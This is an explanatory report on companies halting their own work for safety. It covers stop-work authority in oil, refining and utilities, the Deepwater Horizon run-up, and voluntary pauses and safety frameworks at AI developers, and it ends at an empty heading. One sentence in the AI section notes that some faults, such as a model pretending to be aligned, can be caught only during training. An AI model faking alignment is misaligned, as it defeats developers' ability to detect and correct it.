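# When companies halt their own work for safety: evidence from high-hazard industries and AI companies

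## What it means for a company to halt its own work

A company halts its own work for safety when it stops something it could lawfully continue, because someone with the power to stop it thinks that continuing may cause serious harm. An oil company may suspend drilling at a well, a drug maker may end a trial early, and a mining company may close a mine that still earns money. In 2026 two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also paused parts of their work. The AI cases are few and recent, so most of the evidence about such decisions comes from older industries, where companies have faced them for decades and have often carried on despite clear warnings.

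A halt is voluntary if the company stops without a legal order, and forced if a regulator, court or government orders it to stop. The distinction is not always clear, since a firm may stop because it expects an order soon. Commercial pressure to continue, which comes from cost, schedule, investors and rivals, works against both kinds of halt and tends to be strongest when safety matters most. In *How to design a safety organization*, the systems engineer David Woods (2012) drew that lesson from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He argued that safety investments are "most important when least affordable", because an organisation in a hurry is using up its safety margins.

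### Who gives the order

A halt has a trigger (the event, finding or threshold that sets it off), a scope (which work stops and which continues), a length, and a restart condition (what must be true before work resumes). All four vary with the rank of the person who orders the halt.

At the smallest scale, an individual worker halts a job. US rules for offshore oil (in the eCFR) require operators to give everyone on a facility stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they believe is unsafe without being punished. The authority applies to imminent danger, meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The word "imminent" fits a gas leak much better than a pipe that has been corroding for two years. The order covers the task in hand, and anyone who hears it must obey at once. The halt may last only minutes. The worker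 who calls it does not control when it ends, because work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed.

A site manager can shut down a whole platform or plant, typically after an alarm or a bad reading, for hours or weeks until inspection or repair has dealt with the fault. But the manager may not feel free to do so. While the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, the manager of the neighbouring Claymore platform waited for permission from shore before stopping production, and Claymore kept feeding the fire, according to a survivor's account in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018).

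Only the top of a company can stop a whole line of work, and it can do so because of a judgment about the future, without an alarm or accident. One example is Anthropic's pause of November 2026, where "pause" means an AI company's temporary, voluntary halt to some training, testing or release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training the next model by at least six weeks to make it safer and harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no incident prompted the decision. A halt like this ends when the chief executive is satisfied, unless the company has written down a restart condition beforehand.

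Outside bodies can also order or recommend a halt. In Arctic exploratory drilling, the US offshore regulator may order a company to shut down all or part of its operations if the company's plan for correcting faults found by auditors, or its progress on that plan, is unsatisfactory. The regulator does not have to show that danger is imminent, and the company cannot decide on its own to restart. A data monitoring committee, the panel of outside experts who review a drug trial's results as they come in, can only advise the trial's sponsor to stop. The sponsor makes the decision, so the halt remains voluntary, though a sponsor that ignored the advice would be expected to explain why.

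### Timely, credible, performative

A halt is timely if it starts when the warning is available and before the harm. When a warning became available is hard to judge. Woods points out that the first signs of trouble are always uncertain and open to other interpretations, are often scattered across departments, and look strong and unambiguous only after the failure. A fair judgment of timeliness therefore has to consider what information people had at the time and whether any of it had reached someone who could stop the work.

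A company's promise to halt is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so would hurt the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but sincerity is not enough to make the promise credible. The trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which nobody outside can observe, and the promise doesn't specify who would check whether the company had kept it or any penalty for breaking it. The company would also have to change its mind just when doing so would hurt it most.

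Promises that include a number are easier to check. Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a collection of extracts from these frameworks by the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes xAI's commitment to deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. An outsider could use the test results to check whether xAI had kept this commitment, but without them would have to take the company's word. xAI also developed the test itself, with an outside partner.

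A halt is performative if the company announces it as a safety measure but the risky work barely changes. Whether this happens depends largely on the halt's scope. If a firm stops selling a hazardous product but its staff keep making and using it, the halt protects only its customers, and it protects almost no one if the danger lies in making the product. This can happen without anyone lying. Woods describes safety departments that slide into compiling paperwork to show that the organisation meets requirements, and a manager who chooses a halt's scope for convenience can likewise produce a halt that looks like a safety measure but barely reduces the risk.

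### When a halt pays

Some invented round figures show why a sensible firm might carry on when everyone around it would prefer it to stop. Suppose that a day's halt costs $1 million and an accident costs $10 billion. Write *p* for the amount by which the halt lowers the chance of an accident. The halt pays when

```
p × (loss from an accident) > (cost of the halt)
p > $1 million / $10 billion = 1 in 10,000
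```

According to speakers at the National Academies workshop, Piper Alpha produced oil worth $5 million a day at its peak in 1979, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster had cost the oil company BP about $70 billion by 2018. Halting production delays the income from oil more than it destroys it.

*p* is how much the halt reduces the chance of an accident, not the chance itself. If the crew goes home for a day and comes back to the same faulty valve, the halt has only delayed the accident, so *p* is close to zero however dangerous the valve is.

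Now suppose that the firm bears only a tenth of the loss, $1 billion, and that workers, neighbours and taxpayers bear the rest. The firm's break-even rises to 1 in 1,000. If the true figure is 1 in 3,000, the halt is worth its cost to society as a whole but not to the firm. Liability law gives a firm more reason to halt by making it pay for more of the damage. One limit is that a bankrupt firm cannot pay. Amodei wants to keep existing liability for AI companies but thinks that it cannot ensure safety without regulation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

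If a rival keeps working during the halt and takes $4 million of the firm's business each day, the halt now costs the firm $5 million a day, and its break-even rises to 1 in 200. Society doesn't lose the $4 million, because the rival gains it. But the rival may create new risk by working faster to use the opening. If that new risk cancels half of what the halt removed, the halt must remove twice as much risk to be worthwhile, and society's break-even rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is still 25 times lower than the firm's.

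A longer halt is harder to justify. At $5 million a day, a six-week halt costs $210 million, and a firm that bears $1 billion of the loss would have to believe that the halt cuts the chance of an accident by 21 percentage points. If both firms stopped together, neither would gain on the other, and the break-even for a one-day halt would fall back to 1 in 1,000. Woods compares safety to a fishery, where each crew gains by taking a little more until no fish remain. He is writing about managers within one organisation, but the comparison fits rival firms at least as well. He also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people who communicate, trust each other and share norms often manage such resources well.

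### The burden of proof

The arithmetic requires a value for *p*, but usually nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. No one on a drilling rig can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Whether work stops then depends on the burden of proof, which can require someone to show that the work is safe before it continues or that it is dangerous before it stops.

Under either rule, a company may stop work that was safe or continue work that was not, and guarding harder against one mistake makes the other more likely. The political scientist Larry Heimann, in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993; online 2013), built a theory of organisational reliability around both kinds of mistake, which statisticians call type I and type II errors, and applied it to the American space agency NASA. The break-even figures suggest erring towards stopping, because when an accident costs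 ten thousand times as much as a day's delay, a rule that stops work when there is doubt can be wrong very often and still cost less than the alternative.

Offshore operators in US waters work under one rule before start-up and another afterwards. A new or significantly modified facility must stay idle until a review confirms, among other things, that its construction meets the specifications and that staff have finished their training. Once the facility is running, work continues by default until someone sees imminent danger.

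AI companies' rules are just as mixed. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, in METR's extracts, signatories will develop or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, but the developer also defines the risk levels. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under Meta's framework, if a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible in a way that nothing else does, development stops while staff investigate. The burden of proof then shifts to those who want to continue, and much depends on how readily the company concludes that a model has met that condition.

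### What the record leaves out

Nearly everything known about halts comes from accident investigations. After an accident, investigators look for a moment when someone could have stopped work, and they generally find one. They seldom examine the many days when the same warning appeared and no accident followed. Their reports are therefore useful for understanding why people continued working, but they are not a reliable guide to how often stopping would have been right.

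Successful halts are mostly missing from the evidence because no accident follows them, so from outside they look like false alarms. If the firm whose break-even accident risk is 1 in 1,000 halts a thousand times at exactly that risk, it prevents one accident on average, which covers the cost of all the halts. But nobody can identify the accident it prevented, so critics see a thousand interruptions with no visible benefit.

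The software engineer John Allspaw (2019) compared two cases from finance. On 1 August 2012, a system failure wrecked the trading firm Knight Capital in under an hour, and commentators and the official report faulted the firm for not halting at once. In July 2015, the New York Stock Exchange found a serious fault in its own systems and halted for several hours, which critics called unnecessary. Allspaw and three colleagues, including Woods, wrote to the *New York Times* to praise the exchange for accepting the loss of profit and reputation. The newspaper rejected the letter and ran a piece that called the exchange bumbling and irrelevant. Allspaw is not a neutral source, and the cases differ because part of the exchange's system had already stopped working, which made it harder to carry on. Still, a manager who followed both cases would have seen one company criticised for not halting and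 the other for halting.

A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because companies choose which of their halts to announce and have an incentive to announce the ones that make them look good.

### How an AI model is made, and where a company can pause

An AI model of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic build consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model, so companies guard them against theft.

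Making a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it and a program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Developers also use this stage to work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as they intend, including in situations they did not foresee. During evaluation, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, often alternating between testing and more training. The company may then use the model internally, for instance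 to write company software, and may release it to the public as an online service or as weights that anyone can download.

A company can pause at any of these stages, and its choice determines which risks the pause addresses. Holding back a release keeps criminals among the public from using a model, but it does not stop a thief from taking the weights or the model from doing damage on the company's own computers. According to METR's extracts from its framework, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, must restrict deployment if it cannot make a model safe enough for users, and must pause further development if it cannot make the weights secure enough. Delaying pretraining means there are no new weights to leak, though every earlier model stays in use. Pausing reinforcement learning or evaluation makes sense when the model can already act on real systems during training or testing. METR adds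 that developers can detect and correct some faults, such as a model that pretends to be aligned, only during training.

Some of these pauses are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Customers notice when a product fails to appear, but hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it has stopped using a model internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal use among the things the public and policymakers know least about. Releasing a model's weights for download is the one step a company cannot halt afterwards, because other people already have copies.

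## Stop-work authority: letting any worker halt a job

Companies in dangerous industries commonly promise their own staff that they will halt unsafe work. In 2010, the consulting firm RAD Group surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, and 97% said their company let them stop work when they saw something unsafe. Four of the firm's staff reported the results in *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011). Workers have a chance to use stop-work authority on every shift, so there is much more evidence about it than about chief executives' promises to pause.

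### From the stop to the restart

Stop-work programmes differ in detail but follow mostly the same steps. The United Steelworkers' model, in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), is stricter than many companies' own policies because the union wrote it as a target for negotiations. Suppose a pipefitter at a refinery is about to unbolt a length of pipe and notices that it is still hot.

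The fitter stops work, warns anyone else in danger and contacts the union steward. A supervisor clears the area, keeps others out, records the event as a formal use of the authority and brings in the plant's safety committee. Managers and union representatives then investigate together, with technical experts if either side wants them. The company may not give the job to another worker, on that shift or a later one, until the fitter, the union and the employer are all satisfied.

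If the pipe is safe, the job goes ahead as planned. If it still contains hot oil, the company has to make it safe, and qualified people have to check the result before work resumes. Workers on every shift are then told what has changed. The company records the stop in a database, looks for patterns and uses the case in training. It must not punish the fitter, even if the stop proves unnecessary, and it should give the fitter some public credit if the fitter agrees.

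Under the union's model, the fitter can stop a job but can only recommend to a supervisor that a whole processing unit be shut down. California's 2017 safety rule for oil refineries divides the power in a similar way. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury, and may recommend shutting down a unit. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may shut it down, though that operator doesn't need management's permission. Reasons for this caution include the expense of stopping a large process and the dangers that a hasty stop can create. The US offshore rule in the eCFR makes the person in charge of the work responsible for stopping it in an orderly and safe way.

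### Where the idea comes from

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls the andon cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team cannot fix the fault quickly. The US Navy has a comparable rule for flight operations on aircraft carriers. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites a 1987 description by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of how the lowest-ranking people there could suspend operations. In both places, the person closest to the work is likely to see trouble first, and there is no time to ask a manager and wait for an answer.

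A third related idea is the legal right to refuse unsafe work. US workplace safety regulations let workers refuse imminently dangerous work, without reprisal, until government inspectors can investigate. Federal mining law gives a similar right to everyone who works at a mine, including contractors and truck drivers, if they first tell the mine's operator about the danger and give it a chance to respond. But a right to refuse covers only a person's own work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* explains that workers do not have the same legal protection when they stop someone else's work. They generally have to rely on the company's promise not to punish them for it.

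The US government made stop-work authority a legal requirement offshore. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, companies could choose whether to follow the industry's recommended practices for managing safety. The regulator made those practices compulsory that October and then proposed several additions. One would authorise and "make responsible" all personnel to stop dangerous work, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements*. The regulator issued the final version in April 2013, and it took effect that June.

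Operators must now explain the authority to all new staff, review it at every safety meeting and include it in every written analysis of a job's hazards. If the programme falls short, the regulator can impose fines or, at worst, start proceedings to disqualify the company from operating offshore. The stop-work section of the rule also requires a written record of each decision to resume work, but not a count of stops. California's refinery rule goes further by requiring employers to document every process shutdown and every recommendation to shut one down, including those that managers rejected.

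The offshore rule changed little for the companies involved in the disaster. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had stop-work programmes when the well blew out. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, pointed out in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that the new rule required the same type of programme. The board also criticised the rule's treatment of contractors, who made up 118 of the 126 people aboard. The rule gives contractors stop-work authority, but it requires an operator to consult only its own employees about how the safety programme works.

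Some contractors have had no authority to stop work. In 2007 a contractor's crew was repainting the inside of a water tunnel at a hydroelectric plant in Colorado when a solvent fire killed five people. The contract gave stop-work authority to employees of the plant's owner, Xcel Energy, but not to the painters.

### How often workers intervene

RAD's survey has the most detailed figures on what workers do when they see something unsafe, though RAD sells training and consulting. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in oil and gas services, and they ranged from labourers on drilling rigs to chief operating officers. *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) reports that respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 39% of them. About four in five interventions changed the other person's behaviour at once,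 so workers immediately stopped only about a third of the unsafe acts they saw. About half of the interventions led to a lasting change.

Workers intervened more often, in 62% of cases, when they also filled in a card for their company's safety observation programme. It's unclear whether the card prompted them to speak up, since they may have been more likely to fill one in after they had already intervened.

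RAD also asked people why they stayed silent. About a quarter said that the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth said that speaking up would make no difference. Respondents reported that people reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. Some of these reactions may arise because workers misjudge one another. About 82% said that other people usually act unsafely because they don't want to make the extra effort, but only 8% gave this as the usual reason for their own unsafe acts. Most (58.7%) said that they usually hadn't realised they were acting unsafely. A worker who assumes that a colleague is being lazy is likely to sound accusing, when a plain warning might have been enough.

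RAD concluded that workers need better skills for intervening. As a training firm, it benefits from that conclusion, and the evidence is weaker than it appears. The two main reasons account for less than half of the answers, and neither article breaks down the rest. EHS Today reports that respondents did not blame discouragement by their supervisors, but in Safety+Health, RAD's director of training, Michael Allen, lists fear of retribution among the concerns that stop-work policies had failed to address. The magazine also misreports the main result, writing that more than 60% of workers would not speak up if they saw something unsafe. The 60% figure is the approximate share of unsafe acts that workers let pass, and the same worker may speak up on one occasion but not another.

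In November 2012, a fatal explosion hit a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and the offshore regulator found that contractors had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. The accident happened before the stop-work rule took effect, so it does not show whether the rule works. However, the Chemical Safety Board considered the rule's protections against retaliation inadequate.

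The survey is also limited because it asked about other people's unsafe acts, such as failing to lock a machine before working on it. Donald Holmstrom, a former director at the Chemical Safety Board, distinguished personal safety from process safety at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018). Personal safety concerns slips, falls and similar injuries to individuals, while process safety concerns failures of whole systems that could end in catastrophe. A company can have very few injuries and still have a major accident. Anyone can see that a colleague has no harness, but pressure building up in a well shows only in instruments and tests, and one worker may not have enough of the readings to justify a stop.

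The offshore rule limits stop-work authority to imminent danger, so it may not cover the loss of a single safety barrier. High-hazard plants rely on several barriers so that if one fails, the others still hold, and the first failure may not create imminent danger. The Chemical Safety Board argues that the loss of a critical barrier should be enough to justify a stop even without imminent danger.

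### What workers say about stopping

Interviews and group discussions cover far fewer people than RAD's survey but give a better idea of what workers consider when deciding whether to stop a job. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on whether the individual is willing. According to a summary by Havinga and colleagues, workers worried about how others would react, whether people would find them credible and whether their jobs were secure. Colleagues might also disagree that there was any danger. Support from managers and the team made stopping easier. A written policy also helped because workers could give it as their reason, so junior workers didn't have to set their own judgement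 against a supervisor's.

Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, was more pessimistic about written policies. For a master's thesis, Greenshields interviewed six people with experience of various safety-critical industries in western Canada. They described formal stops as counterproductive because a stop brought paperwork and possibly a reprimand. They said a casual word to a colleague who was standing in the wrong place worked better, although the company's reporting system might then treat the hazard as a near miss.

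Six interviews are too few to establish that formal schemes fail in general. An informal warning can get somebody to step out from under a load, but it is much less likely to halt a job that a supervisor, two contractors and a client all want finished by evening. A worker might need a policy to point to in that situation. The two studies are easier to reconcile if formal authority helps mainly when informal persuasion has failed, as it may.

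### A water utility where stopping was routine

Focus groups and surveys rely on memory, and people tend to remember the dramatic stops. Havinga and colleagues observed ordinary work instead. The lead author spent three months at a water utility, riding along with six repair crews made up of ten operators. Some operators worked alone in a truck and mostly fixed small leaks, while others worked in pairs with an excavator on larger pipes. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew considered leaving, or decided to leave, a job unfinished at the time assigned.

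By that measure, crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Crews usually rang the office that scheduled the repairs, explained what the job needed and drove on to the next one. They did not have to win an argument to do so. New operators swapped tips about which jobs to hand back as part of learning the trade.

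Crews gave practical reasons for stopping: another crew had better tools or more people, the job would run past the end of the shift, or the repair would cut off a whole street's water at dinner time. They did not think of these as safety decisions, although some plainly made the work safer. One operator told the researchers that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not got into trouble.

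The utility's written procedures had much less effect. Crews had to complete a checklist before common hazardous tasks, and the rules implied that they should stop if they could not meet an item. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to meet. They ticked it, crossed it or left it blank, and did the job as usual. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same impossible item. Crews also skimmed the slow parts of vehicle inspections, because inspecting a pair's vehicles thoroughly could take two hours.

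The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. An operator found that the leak was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer, and rang the office to ask for one. He hadn't opened the checklist, but he knew what it required. Unlike the items that were impossible to meet, this one could make the work safer if the crew waited.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies should give crews another way to get the job done, such as a specialist team to call, and should treat handing a job over as a normal part of the work. This is the most useful practical idea in the research on stop-work authority, and it fits the finding that crews carried on when a job was urgent and no other crew was free.

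However, the utility is an easy test of whether workers will stop a job, because most of the observed stops had little to do with danger and a leaking water meter can usually wait until tomorrow. Handing a job to a bigger crew that will finish it faster doesn't show that workers would defy a supervisor over a dangerous one. On a drilling rig, there may be no better-equipped crew to call, and work on the well can't be put off. The paper cautions that it is hard to generalise from a single organisation. It argues that workers in such a place need no special permission or training to stop, but a policy may still help where stopping leads to a row, as it sometimes did for the gas workers in the focus groups.

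### Blame for not stopping

Stop-work authority can also become a way to blame workers. In February 1999, workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California were replacing pipework on a tower while the unit was running. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, spilled onto the hot tower and caught fire, killing four workers. Afterwards the refinery's management, which had a duty to plan the job safely, said the workers had the authority to stop unsafe work and should have used it.

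The offshore rule grants all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. The Chemical Safety Board objected to the word "responsibility", because the rule protects people who stop a job but has no provision for those who fail to stop one. A worker can therefore expect criticism for stopping a job that turns out to be safe or for not stopping one that goes wrong. The board warned that some workers might respond by trying not to notice hazards, since it's harder to blame someone who never saw the problem. If they did, stop-work authority would lead to fewer warnings about hazards.

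Many companies use the same wording for stop-work authority. The refrigerant supplier A-Gas gives its employees the "right and responsibility" to refuse risky tasks, and requires everyone on its sites, including visitors, to speak up and stop work when they see a hazard. Some employers also ask workers to sign a pledge that they will stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues note that this pledge can be used to hold workers accountable after an accident.

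Making it a duty to stop unsafe work has some merit, because a nervous junior worker can then tell an angry foreman that the policy requires it, much as the gas workers cited their written policies. But a company can provide that protection without making the worker liable. British law gives offshore workers' elected safety representatives powers to act on dangers but states that these powers impose no duty on them. Norwegian law lets safety representatives halt work and frees them from liability for any resulting loss. The United Steelworkers wants contracts to forbid employers from blaming anyone for failing to use stop-work authority.

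Eric Bertolet, the safety manager of a Louisiana contractor, favours stop-work authority but told Safety+Health that it can shift responsibility inappropriately from employers to workers. "We shouldn't provide unsafe work," he said.

### Who decides that it is safe again

A worker's stop can also fail if everyone obeys it but a manager soon overrules the worker. Under the US offshore rule, the operator chooses the person with ultimate work authority, and workers who disagree with that person's decision to resume have no right to bring in the regulator. The Chemical Safety Board wanted them to have that right, as workers do in Britain, Norway and Australia. It expected them to need it rarely, but thought the possibility of an inspection would push managers to settle disputes properly.

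A written right can also fail because of how managers react after someone uses it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-funded institute, describes such a case (CCPS, 2018). A plant's procedures let operators begin an emergency shutdown without approval, and operators said they knew the rule and had trained on it. But management did not support the authority in practice, its investigations undermined the shutdown process, and an explosion injured staff and damaged property.

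The United Steelworkers argues that unions can make the promise of stop-work authority more dependable by writing it into a contract, mainly because an employer will find it harder to retaliate against a group acting through its union than against one person who stopped a job alone. The union's model grew out of a programme that its local branch developed with management at Shell's oil refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

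Other contracts spell out how a stop is resolved. At the Delaware City refinery, a 2021 agreement sends a dispute from the supervisor up to the department manager and the president of the local union, who report to the refinery manager. Workers lose no pay during a stop, even if there turns out to have been no hazard. The steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs accepted a stronger arrangement. If the company and the union disagree about whether a job is safe, the union can go directly to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job in the meantime. An arbitrator who finds a real danger can order the company to correct it before the worker returns. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work resumes only once the people affected reach a consensus.

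| Arrangement | How a stop begins | Who settles a dispute over restarting |
|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | Anyone on the facility stops the work | The person with ultimate work authority, whom the operator chooses |
| British offshore law | At least two safety representatives report an imminent risk to the installation manager, who must tell the regulator | The regulator, if it prohibits the work |
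| Norwegian law | A safety representative halts the work | The labour inspection authority |
| Australian offshore law | A safety representative tells a supervisor, or stops the work if no supervisor is available | The regulator, after an inspection that either of them can request |
| Cleveland-Cliffs contract | An employee refuses the work | An arbitrator |

These arrangements place the burden of proof differently. At Cleveland-Cliffs, a disputed job is on hold until a ruling, at least for the worker who refused it, so the company has a reason to resolve the dispute quickly. Under the US offshore rule, the operator's appointee has to conclude only that there is no imminent danger. That person may know the work better than an arbitrator and could decide much faster, but also works under the operator's schedule and budget.

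The union has an interest in this, since it wants employers to bargain over safety and workers to see the value of membership. It points out that the crews in two of the worst accidents it discusses, including the Deepwater Horizon, had no union. But it doesn't compare accident rates at sites with and without bargained programmes, and it gives no results for Norco.

### Whether the authority prevents accidents

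None of the four studies can answer this. RAD counted interventions, and the other researchers examined how people decide to stop. The United Steelworkers acknowledges that there are few studies of stop-work programmes in the United States. Havinga and colleagues write that attempts to encourage stopping "have had limited success". They draw partly on research into crew resource management, flight-crew training that at first concentrated on teaching people to challenge their superiors. Some courses made trainees more willing to do this in exercises, but researchers have not found that the training as a whole improves safety.

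The Chemical Safety Board, whose evidence comes from accidents, concluded after the Tosco fire that stop-work authority was less effective than planning the job well beforehand. By the time a worker has a reason to stop, the pressure to finish is at its highest, and idle contractors and equipment are already costing money. Whether the job stops then depends on how assertive one person is. After a gas well blowout killed five workers in Oklahoma in 2018, the board described stop-work programmes as a last resort that tends to fail when the wider process is faulty. The United Steelworkers largely agrees. It regards the authority as a backstop and would rather employers removed the hazard.

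The effect on accidents is also difficult to measure. If 97% of workers already have the policy, researchers will struggle to find similar workplaces without it. The number of stops is hard to interpret on its own, because a site that records none may be very safe or may have workers who are afraid to stop a job. Bertolet takes frequent stops as a sign of a deeper problem, while at the water utility they were part of a well-run day. A better test would be to follow similar sites as they change what happens after a stop, for instance by guaranteeing pay or letting an arbitrator settle disputes. Researchers would need to count leaks and near misses as well as deaths, which are too rare at any one plant to reveal a difference.

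## Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha: why work went on

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven men died, the rig sank two days later, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. BOEMRE, then the offshore regulator, investigated jointly with the Coast Guard. Its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) found that all three companies had stop-work policies and that every witness who testified knew about the authority to stop work, but that nobody used it that day.

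### What was holding the oil back

The top of the well was on the seabed, about a mile below the rig. Oil and gas in the rock at the bottom of the well were under high pressure and would flow up any open path. During drilling, the crew held them back with mud, a dense fluid that filled the well and the riser, the wide pipe between the seabed and the rig. In an emergency, the crew could close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well.

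By 20 April the drilling was finished. The crew was sealing the well so that the rig could leave and another could return later to produce the oil. This meant replacing much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter, down to 8,367 feet below sea level. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so a rough calculation gives the pressure that the crew would take off the well, in pounds per square inch (psi):

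```
0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367 feet ≈ 2,350 psi
```

Once the drilling mud was removed, the oil and gas would push harder than the fluid above them, and only the cement at the bottom of the well would hold them in. BP planned to add another barrier only after that.

### Six weeks late and $58 million over budget

BP had told the regulator that the rig would reach its next well by 8 March, so by 20 April the rig was 43 days late. BP and its partners, Anadarko and MOEX, first budgeted about $96 million for Macondo. BP asked for another $27.9 million in January, $27 million in March and $3.5 million in April. The partners agreed each time, which took the total budget to $154.5 million.

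BP judged its staff partly on costs. BOEMRE's panel examined performance reviews of 13 BP employees who worked on Macondo and found that 12 included cost savings as a specific measure. Drilling staff had a target for bringing wells in under budget but no comparable target for occupational safety. In Transocean's bonus formula for rig workers, cost-related items counted for 60% and safety for 20%.

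One cost-saving decision had a large effect on the last day. A lock-down sleeve fastens the well's inner steel pipe to the wellhead, and companies often leave its installation to a cheaper rig that comes later. BP calculated that having the Deepwater Horizon install it would save 5.5 days of rig time and about $2.2 million, or roughly $400,000 a day. But BP wanted to hang 3,000 feet of pipe below the sleeve to weigh it down, so the next cement plug had to go much deeper. The crew would have to remove mud down to 3,367 feet below the seabed, instead of the usual 300. By the formula above, the extra depth accounts for about 860 of the 2,350 psi. The panel found no evidence that BP had assessed this risk.

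A day's halt cost $400,000 and the disaster cost BP about $70 billion, so for the company as a whole, a halt was worth the money if it cut the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 175,000. But for the managers, a delay would show up in the well's budget, and a disaster probably wouldn't happen. On the day of the blowout, a contractor asked for an extra cleaning run to help the sleeve fit properly. John Guide, who managed the well's operations for BP from Houston, replied: "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed."

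### What the project did stop for

BP did halt work at Macondo when it thought continuing was unsafe. On 9 April it stopped drilling at 18,360 feet. Mud has to be heavy enough to hold back the fluids in the rock but light enough not to crack the rock, and BP no longer had a workable range between those limits. Pumping the lightest usable mud around the well would have raised its effective weight to 14.4 or 14.5 pounds per gallon, and the well had already leaked mud at 14.5. A BP geological coordinator wrote that drilling further would "unnecessarily jeopardize the wellbore". The regulator's rules also required a company to specify a safe margin in its permit and suspend drilling if it could not maintain it.

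The next day, a load hanging from a crane injured a worker's leg. Guide suggested a safety stand-down, a short halt to get the crew's attention, and his manager, David Sims, agreed that recent minor incidents were "worth a timeout". The panel found no evidence of a stand-down beyond the usual daily safety meeting, which generally lasted a few minutes.

A much more serious warning had come on 8 March. The well took a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock, and the crew failed to notice for about 30 minutes. BP's rules required a formal investigation, but Guide only talked to the people involved, who admitted they had "screwed up". Ten of the 11 people involved were on duty again on 20 April. A BP geologist who studied the kick advised colleagues to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it", but the panel found no sign that the study changed how the rig crew watched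 for kicks.

On 17 April, Guide himself wrote to warn Sims that last-minute changes had brought BP's rig supervisors to their wits' end and that the operation would fail "if we continue in this manner". He also asked what authority he had after a reorganisation that had separated engineering from operations. He did not ask for a halt, and the panel found no evidence that anyone resolved the problems he raised.

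### The cement

The crew pumped the cement on 19 April. The well had already lost about 4,000 barrels of mud into the fragile rock, so BP's engineers planned a delicate job with a small volume of cement. Before the job began, some of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had shown that the mixture was unstable, but the warning didn't reach anyone who acted on it. Halliburton does not appear to have reviewed those results properly, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

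BP also decided against running an instrument down the well to check the finished cement. BOEMRE listed this among several choices that contradicted BP's own guidance to keep risk as low as reasonably practical. The panel objected that BP made the decision without weighing the small volume of cement, the poor centring of the steel pipe in the hole, or doubts about whether a valve at the bottom had closed properly. Nobody knows exactly why the cement failed. By the next afternoon, BP was relying on one barrier and had one test left that could show whether that barrier held.

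### The negative pressure test

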